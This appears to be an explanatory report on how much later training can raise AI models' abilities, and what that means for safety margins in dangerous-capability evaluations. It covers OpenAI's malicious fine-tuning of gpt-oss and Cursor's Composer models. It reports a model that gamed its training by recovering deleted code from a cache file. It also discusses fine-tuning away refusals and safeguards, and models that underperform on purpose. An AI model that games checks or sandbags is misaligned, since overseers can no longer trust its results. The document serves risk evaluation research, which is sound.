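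How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning matters less for a safety evaluation than for a company's bills, which rise with the length of the reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord agrees that RL enabled the model to make good use of such long chains of reasoning, so an evaluator who had tested only the older model would have missed both the gain from longer reasoning and the rest. If a model already reasons well, an evaluator can capture the gain from longer reasoning by giving the model enough tokens.

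Ord also examines the gains from additional RL, using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On these charts, raising the score on AIME, the mathematics contest, from about 20% to 80% takes either 100 times as much thinking per question or 10,000 times as much RL compute. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 percentage points for thinking and 15 for RL.

Early increases in RL were nearly free because RL began as a tiny part of training. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total bill by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, which xAI's launch material suggested was true of its Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by

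$$\frac{1+10}{1+1} = 5.5$$

Ord concluded in November 2025 that cheap gains from scaling RL were close to an end.

That conclusion rests on narrow evidence. The slopes come mostly from one company's charts on one mathematics contest, and the later comparison between o3 and GPT-5 assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The evidence also shows only how much more compute helps when the recipe stays much the same. A developer who brings new tasks, new graders or new data to a neglected skill starts again at the early part of the curve, where gains take less compute.

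The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) found that a short run of reasoning RL, fewer than 1,500 steps, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 20 to 30 points on AIME-like tests and about 10 points on a coding benchmark, compared with the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning. It adds that an earlier checkpoint had already done well when given 64 attempts per problem, and that RL turned much of this into better average performance.

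### Cursor's Composer models

Evaluators of open-weight models need to know what another company could do with the weights. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, provides a well-documented case. It built its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training that started from Kimi K2.5. In the first, continued pre-training, the model learned to predict tokens in a large dataset of mostly code, and then had a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The second phase was RL on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Continued pre-training works like ordinary pre-training, but for anyone who tested Kimi K2.5 at its release, it counts as later training, just as the RL does.

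| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The size of the gain depends on who measured Kimi's starting score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests software repair in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points above Cursor's measurement of Kimi and 0.7 above Moonshot's. Cursor itself calls Composer 2 and Kimi similar on that test. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the gain is 14.4 points by Cursor's measurement and 10.9 by Moonshot's.

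The largest gain, 25 points, is on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. Its advantages are that the tasks come from the company's engineers, so the solutions have not leaked into public training data, and that a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public repair benchmarks. But Cursor designed the training to resemble these tasks, and Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company used the benchmark throughout training. Kimi K2.5 had no such preparation for Cursor's tools or its customers' terse requests. Some of the 25 points probably reflect that familiarity, which is valuable to Cursor's customers but is weaker evidence of general programming ability.

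Cursor's vice-president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute used to train Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor would then have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, a ratio hundreds of times the 1% that was typical in 2023. However, The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pre-training, and Cursor has not published a count of operations that would show which is right.

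RL produced only part of the gain. To test the role of continued pre-training, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, followed by identical RL. The copies that were better at predicting code before RL earned higher rewards after it. This suggests that continued pre-training and RL reinforce each other, and that an evaluator who tries only a short RL run may underestimate what someone could do with both.

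During RL, Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions and not only favouring old ones. This is some evidence for that view, and it comes from a far larger model than most experiments on the question have used. But the model could still have had these skills before RL and used them too rarely for them to appear in several attempts.

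When Cursor chose its base model, it compared candidates on coding knowledge, on keeping track of edits to a file, and on how well they predicted its private code. It ignored their scores as coding agents because, in its experience, RL can change those abilities drastically. This probably applies mainly to heavier training, since Qin and colleagues found that a light round of supervised fine-tuning didn't change the ranking of their base models. If RL can also drastically change a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, safety testers may learn more about a released model's potential from its knowledge than from its failures at long tasks.

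Two months later, Cursor trained the same Kimi checkpoint further than before to make Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the tests pass again. As the model began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones. Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. In one case the model recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch such tricks.

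Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from Composer 2's 73.7%. Cursor's added training made up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If this share was calculated the same way as the earlier one, Cursor nearly doubled the compute it added. Composer 2.5's 63.2% on CursorBench cannot be compared with Composer 2's 61.3% because it comes from a later version of the benchmark.

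Some outside evidence confirms that the finished model is good. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. On CursorBench, the vendor's own benchmark, it trailed both by less than two points at their highest settings and beat both at their default settings. CursorBench is slightly more favorable to the model, but the independent index also put it close to the leading models of the time. Someone who had judged Kimi K2.5 by its scores at release would have underestimated how capable further training could make it within months.

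Cursor did not at first disclose that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and admitted it only after outsiders noticed. If they hadn't, outsiders could not have measured its gain over Kimi K2.5, and comparisons between models would have treated Composer 2 as trained from scratch. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reports that Cursor has chosen to train its next model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones. Cursor may have done so as much to stop depending on other companies as because of any limit on what Kimi K2.5 could still learn.

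### Why the same training helps some skills and not others

A project at Thomson Reuters shows how uneven the gains can be within a single model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (*Thomson*, 2026) took Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that already followed instructions and reasoned well, and trained it mainly for work in law, tax and journalism.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Long legal tasks for agents | 70.6 | 85.7 |
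| Questions about long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

The model gained 15 points on legal tasks, where the company had concentrated its effort and the starting model had room to improve. The company also targeted legal research reports, but the starting model already wrote them well. Its mathematics scores were already close to the ceiling. It had plenty of room to improve at coding, but the company did not target coding, and the model got slightly worse at it.

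The gain on long documents needs a different explanation. The original model probably already had the skill, but something about its default behaviour or the test set-up kept its score down. An intermediate version, which Thomson Reuters had trained only to change the model's values, already scored 74.6, and that kind of training could hardly have taught the model to read long documents. The smaller Thomson model's results support this explanation. It started from the newer Qwen3.6-35B, which already scored 73.8 on these tests, and ended at 74.1. A large measured gain can therefore mean that the first test understated what the model could do.

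The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, experiments and reusable tools. An attacker with a proven recipe would need closer to $450,000, while one who had to work out the recipe would need much more.

Model size also matters, partly because small models lack more of the basics. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gained elementary skills from post-training, such as issuing correctly formed tool commands, and could then solve tasks they had always failed. The largest models tested mostly became more consistent. On a test of tool use, post-training raised the share of tasks a model never solved for three of the four largest models and lowered it for all of the smallest. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how many new tasks post-training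 enables a large model to solve.

Evaluators can learn what post-training is likely to improve in a model from versions that others have already trained. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined 18 such versions of two small base models, released by different groups. Independent RL runs on the same base model tended to improve performance on the same problems. Existing trained versions predicted those improvements better than any measurement of the base model, including how often it already solved a problem. This gives evaluators an easy check for popular open-weight models, but only for skills that somebody has already trained.

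Few developers openly train models for attacks or weapons, so versions post-trained for those skills are the least likely to exist. Those skills may also have the most room for improvement, as METR suspected of GPT-4. A developer can find out how much they can improve only by doing the training itself, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

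## What happened when models were deliberately trained for dangerous tasks?

Deliberate training added little dangerous ability in the best-documented case, OpenAI's August 2025 test of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Most of the model's improvement in biology came from ending its refusals and letting it search the web, and its hacking skill hardly changed. But gpt-oss had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and later efforts with other models produced larger gains in cybersecurity.

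### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a text-only reasoning model with about 117 billion parameters, it trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

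OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, has good RL infrastructure, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own best RL methods, which few real attackers would have.

OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology and cybersecurity. To stop the refusals, it used a round of RL that rewarded compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general science scores held up. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on specialist material while the model used a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it thought the model was far from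 High and that extra fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

The final tests used questions and challenges that OpenAI had kept out of training. In cybersecurity, these were professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps. One of the biology tests, TroubleshootingBench, was a new test that scientists wrote from procedures they had used in their own laboratories and nobody could look up online. Because the models could browse, OpenAI also blocked websites that contained answers.

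Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. They did not give the three open-weight models the same malicious training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already have done with them.

### Ending refusals and adding ability

The released gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about the stages of making and using a biological weapon because it refused to answer. After training, it beat the rough expert score of 20%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every version without refusals could already bring together information on all five stages, so the rise from zero overstates how much the model learned from training.

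The released model seldom refused the harmless-looking questions on the other biology tests, so refusals cannot explain the gains there. Wallace and colleagues still attribute most of the biology improvement to the combined effect of removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. The browsing gain is partly elicitation, since the released model could already use a browser and an evaluator could have supplied one. The specialist training accounts for the rest of the improvement.

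| Biology test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
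| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36% | Below | Below |

The model fell furthest short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On ProtocolQA it scored below the median expert's 42%, although OpenAI had created training data to address this weakness. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would have to solve such problems repeatedly, so the shortfall matters more than the good scores on written questions.

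The trained model was roughly level with o3 on only one test, where it scored one point higher. In OpenAI's model card, which gives results for a slightly different version, o3 scored higher on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the trained model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing, but SecureBio judged that it was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve performance.

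In cybersecurity, ending refusals could add almost nothing, because the released model had never refused these tests. Browsing did not help much either. The trained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed 3 points below o3's. Without hints, every model failed every cyber range scenario it attempted.

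The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues conclude that more cybersecurity training was unlikely to help much, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent. But if general weaknesses were holding the model back, a company that made it a better agent for ordinary office work might also make it a better attacker, even without training it to attack.

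OpenAI's scoring of the challenges may also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI reported pass@12, which would miss part of any gain in first-attempt success, and in many of the mathematics experiments that was mostly the kind of gain RL produced. Such a gain would matter a good deal to an intruder on a live network, who may get only one attempt before someone notices.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what sheer persistence could achieve. They fitted the curve

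$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for the fact that repeated attempts tend to fail in similar ways. With $\alpha = 1$ the attempts are independent and this is the ordinary formula for pass@k. An $\alpha$ below 1 means that each extra attempt helps less. On this curve, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. OpenAI's model card describes 16 attempts per challenge, so the figure is a long extrapolation. Wallace and colleagues think that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

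### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to criticise its method. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI took up five of METR's seven proposals for stronger elicitation but only two of its six proposals for additional tests and checks. Across all three reviewers, it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

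Some of the advice improved the study. OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, then retested all of them. It also added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures after METR asked for material closer to ProtocolQA.

METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model in the "High" category, or its reasons for choosing them. When METR raised this a second time, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had registered them. The exact threshold matters because the older o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all but one of the four biology tests then in use, ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA was all that kept o3 below High, a few points on that test could decide the classification. Outsiders can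 see that gpt-oss scored lower than o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold.

The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that improved version without having the start-up's money or expertise. This omission is serious for an open-weight model because a company could do this without any harmful intent, and Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 has since shown that a business will pay for extensive retraining.

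METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise.

### How far the small gain generalises

Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements but no dramatic ones, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL on a broad range of tasks. Similarly, METR tentatively concluded from GPT-4 that large gains are hard to find after competent post-training. Post-training can add much more to a model that has had no such training, as it did for the base models that Qin and colleagues tested on software repair. An evaluator who applied the gpt-oss result to a base model, or to a model whose developer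 had neglected agent skills, could badly underestimate how much an attacker might improve it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the study also fell short of a true worst case. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For instance, it covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no newly discovered flaws in real software. They used simple tools around the model, relied mainly on RL, and did not try to add knowledge through further pre-training. The attacker they imagined, with specialised data and millions of dollars, could have improved on some of this. They measured how much OpenAI gained from a competent effort in limited time, and a more determined effort might have gained more.

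Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier worked on password-locked models, reached a similar view in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, an essay on the release. Greenblatt considers the elicitation reasonable for a low or moderate effort but doubts that the tests rule out High capability in biology. Greenblatt put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet the threshold at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at about 35%. These are personal estimates, but the one for o3 matters because scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 really was below High.

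The finding that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could already do is better supported, because those models came close to it on most of the biology tests without being trained for dangerous tasks. But the finding covers only one release, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High even if no single release added much.

### Larger gains in cybersecurity

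In September 2026, Li and colleagues, an independent team of seven, reported much better results from training open-weight models for cybersecurity in *Feyospace-v1*. They trained three Qwen models with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters. They report average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce documented flaws in real software, and 10.49% on a pool of capture-the-flag challenges.

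The reported gains are percentages, which could mean percentage points or a share of the starting score. The team's most successful model, based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, reached 63.24% on CyberGym. Assuming it improved by the average amount, it started at about 39% if the gains are in percentage points and about 51% if they are relative. Its gain was therefore probably between 12 and 24 points, while the gain for gpt-oss was barely measurable. If the figure for capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of test OpenAI used, is relative, a model that started at 40% would have ended at only about 44%.

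The model's score of 63.24% put it tenth on the official CyberGym leaderboard on 1 September 2026, and all three models ranked first among those of similar size. They were still well behind the leading closed models. GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8% and Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. CyberGym tests models on known flaws, and a model may be worse at discovering new flaws than at reproducing known ones.

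For an evaluator, the size of the team matters as much as the scores. Li and colleagues describe severe funding constraints, so they may well have had less to spend than the attacker in OpenAI's study, but they clearly had a great deal of expertise. They argue that a lack of suitable training material limits teams like theirs more than model size does, which fits with OpenAI's admission that its own material was thin. The comparison suggests that the small gain for gpt-oss is a poor estimate of what a skilled group can add to other open-weight models, although the two projects used different models and tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the data.

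Specialised training can also add to a model that a leading developer has already finished. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders. Neowin gives these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The gain on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn known flaws into working exploits, is over 13 points, about half the starting score. But OpenAI also trained its cyber models to refuse less, so part of each gain could come from fewer refusals.

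The next version shows the two effects more clearly. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of requests in sensitive categories such as developing chains of exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on, completes 1.5% with its usual safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. The two models differ much less in ability, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is not always better. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym, as SecurityBrief UK reports. It was also better at finding unknown flaws in open-source software, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* credits to its specialised training, but worse at writing up its discoveries. On ExploitBench, another test of exploitation, Sol did better when each model had 300 turns, and its lead was smaller at 600.

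Sol's lead on ExploitBench suggests that refusals lowered its score little, so the specialised training apparently added little on that test. The gains it did produce were on the tasks OpenAI had trained for. OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity and neither Critical.

### Newer tests before and after release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says developers need to run worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning before releasing open weights. Two evaluations from the preceding summer did not go as far as OpenAI had a year earlier.

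The AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Before the release, it fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these copies offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models already provided. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the copies were meant to estimate "latent capability with safeguards removed". The company reports no training to make Inkling better at biology or hacking, so its result provides little evidence about what an attacker could teach the model.

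In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short security tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

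AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and says that its results therefore probably underestimate them slightly. "Slightly" may be right for the gains from better prompts and tools, but it seems too low for deliberate post-training, given what Li and colleagues achieved with smaller models. Defenders' lead time of a few months could shrink further if someone trains a downloaded model specifically for attacks. AISI also says it can't tell whether a model stalls partway through an attack because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. If the problem is sustaining a plan, ordinary agent training might fix it.

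### Training models for biology

Biology has no equivalent of the large cybersecurity gains, and one reason may be that skills carry over less well from one biological problem to another. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 small models on harmless tasks. The models had to work out how a genetic variant leads to disease, choose a promising drug target, or infer what a protein does. Each combined a language model of up to a few billion parameters with a second model trained on DNA, RNA or protein data. The researchers tested them on problems like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, such as those involving a disease or species absent from the training data.

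Supervised fine-tuning reliably raised scores on familiar problems. In the genetic-variant task, the smaller Qwen model went from 68% after one pass through the training data to about 90% after 16. But its accuracy on unfamiliar molecular networks peaked at around 73% after two to four passes and fell to about 68% after 32. In the drug-target experiments, the decline from the peak was about 18 points. RL after fine-tuning recovered part of this loss, adding about 5 points on unfamiliar problems in the genetic task.

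This could mislead an evaluator in either direction. A model fine-tuned on questions that resemble the evaluation may score very well and still be of little use for a new pathogen. But if the evaluator fine-tunes for too long and then tests the model on something unfamiliar, a low score may reflect poor training, and a more careful attacker could do better. Fesser and colleagues also found that further pre-training on general biology text made both later stages more effective. OpenAI did not try that with gpt-oss, which is one more reason to think its biology result was not the maximum.

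These experiments used small models and harmless prediction tasks, and the drug-target test included only one unfamiliar disease, a liver cancer. Fesser and colleagues graded only final answers, so some models may have succeeded through shortcuts. None of the tasks involved laboratory work, where gpt-oss was weakest.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

A developer can also try to limit what later training can achieve by withholding the knowledge that training would build on. In Qu's terms, this would make the model acquisition-limited, so RL would have little to reinforce until someone supplied the missing knowledge.

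OpenAI took two such measures with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the pre-training data, and it cut several other biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the halving had any effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability that had learned from the full datasets. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had apparently made no difference. Wallace and colleagues infer that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

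The comparison is weak evidence on filtering in general. The two models may differ in many other ways, and a model will usually still learn a fact that appears in hundreds of documents if half of them are removed. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the hazardous documents altogether, and Wallace and colleagues list restoring them as a possible source of further gains. Greenblatt was unsure that the filter had done anything, because removing virology texts should have lowered the virology scores, which looked normal.

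More thorough filtering has worked better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards from the pre-training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as post-training defences did. The best methods for making a finished model forget something withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering makes an attack harder but not impossible, since an attacker with the missing documents and enough computing power can still train the model on them.

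Results are less encouraging for biology foundation models, which learn from biological data such as genetic sequences. Scale AI studied these models and reports that fine-tuning can get around their safeguards and recover dangerous knowledge that remains in them.

Filtering probably works better in some domains than in others. Thinking Machines points out that much dangerous biology consists of experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions to use, that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily infer. It concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might still reconstruct some of what the developer removed. Filtering is likely to offer much less protection against hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming that no developer of a coding model would leave out of the training data.

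## How large a safety margin should an evaluation add?

The right margin depends mainly on how long a test result has to stay valid and on who could train the model in the meantime. Leading models are improving so quickly on software tasks that a result meant to last six months should leave room for about a threefold rise, although part of that rise comes from new base models. If the developer publishes the weights, no fixed margin is guaranteed to be enough, because the result has to hold for as long as anyone uses them.

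### Training first or keeping a distance

An evaluator can allow for later gains by doing some of the later training now, fine-tuning the model on the relevant skill and scoring the improved version, or by testing the model as it stands and requiring its score to stay some margin below the danger threshold. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator measure some of the gain, but it takes money and expertise, and it shows only what that evaluator achieved with that training. A margin costs little to add, but the evaluator has to choose its size without that measurement.

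METR's elicitation guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work. Evaluators start with a model that has had at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working as an agent, and they give it the best scaffolding they have. They then run the model on practice tasks, separate from the final test, and classify its failures.

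| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a little training or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task | The model refuses, or submits an answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left | Fix it and rerun, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off: easy to correct on one task, but the correction may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to remove it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |
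| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to remove it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |

Patching matters most on long tasks. If a model makes a trivial mistake at step 12 of 30, it gets a correction and continues, so its score approximates what it would achieve after some ordinary agent training. With patching, some of gpt-oss's failed attacks on simulated networks might have counted as successes, because most of its problems had little to do with hacking.

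The evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that any safety margin they calculated is large enough. METR recommends checking both claims later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with agents' actual performance. It also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the result. These checks are the most useful part of the guidelines because they would gradually show how large a margin needs to be. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published them.

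An evaluation needs a safety margin even if the model is fine-tuned first. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives several reasons why fine-tuning can leave ability hidden. For example, human demonstrations may be a poor guide for a model that works differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, and a model trained to imitate the humans might lose that advantage.

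Training tasks are also hard to choose. If they closely resemble the test, the model may learn the test itself, including skills it did not have before. If they differ too much, training may not fix a weakness that lowers the final score. Dangerous tasks are scarce, so an evaluator may have only ten, five for training and five for testing, and can easily run into either problem.

### What companies have committed to

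The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model could grow considerably before it reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with promises to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

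The figures had already caused problems. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. The company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Anthropic's reasons for dropping the number are fair, but the number did some good, since the company could hardly have reported a missing buffer if its policy had never required one.

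Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets no numeric margin and no standard for how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence about what its models can do and its reasoning about the remaining risk. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Outsiders can judge Anthropic's arguments, but they have no preset margin to check the company against.

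In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to elicit a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound (quoted in AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). That is the right starting point, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how far above the lower bound the model's true capabilities might be. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026), but the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its risk decisions. By August, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because Astra had come close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

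The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They must also monitor their models after release, which may help them notice capability gains that their tests missed.

A December 2025 assessment suggests that most companies had not done the preliminary work needed to set a safety margin. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They hold that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. The median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers thresholds. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored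 only 39% on this part, the lowest such score among the four parts. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition a company has no fixed limit from which to measure a margin.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but that was before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The law may discourage them from writing down more. The SaferAI researchers note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be easier to prove against a company that commits to a sixfold buffer than against one that promises an appropriate margin.

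### What a particular actor could achieve

Nobody can test everything people might do with a model, so Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend a narrower question that they say developers increasingly ask: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, but this is a position paper and does not set company policy.

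To apply this standard, an evaluator writes down an attacker's money, skills, data and time, then tries to do what that attacker would do. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did this for an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons similarly describes a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities. The description matters as much as the score, because a reader who thinks the likely attacker has ten times the money can see that the result doesn't cover that case.

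Redwood Research explains when such a test can set an upper limit on what attackers could achieve. The developer uses a "bounding adversary", a team of testers at least as capable as the attackers, so if the testers fail, the attackers should fail too. Judging whether the team is capable enough means comparing the two groups' labour and skill. In the essay's example, a hundred full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of terrorists who work alone, and each contractor is probably more skilled. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's objection that a failed test sets no upper bound. It can set one, but only for a particular group of attackers and only with the methods available at the time.

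Basing the safety margin on a bounding adversary does not help if the model deliberately underperforms. Its results could mislead a large team as easily as a small one, so evaluators need separate evidence that the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

The limit also becomes outdated when someone publishes a better way to train or equip models, because attackers can then use methods that the testers didn't have. Redwood Research suggests that developers either forecast such improvements or repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests works as long as the weights stay on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a result is worrying.

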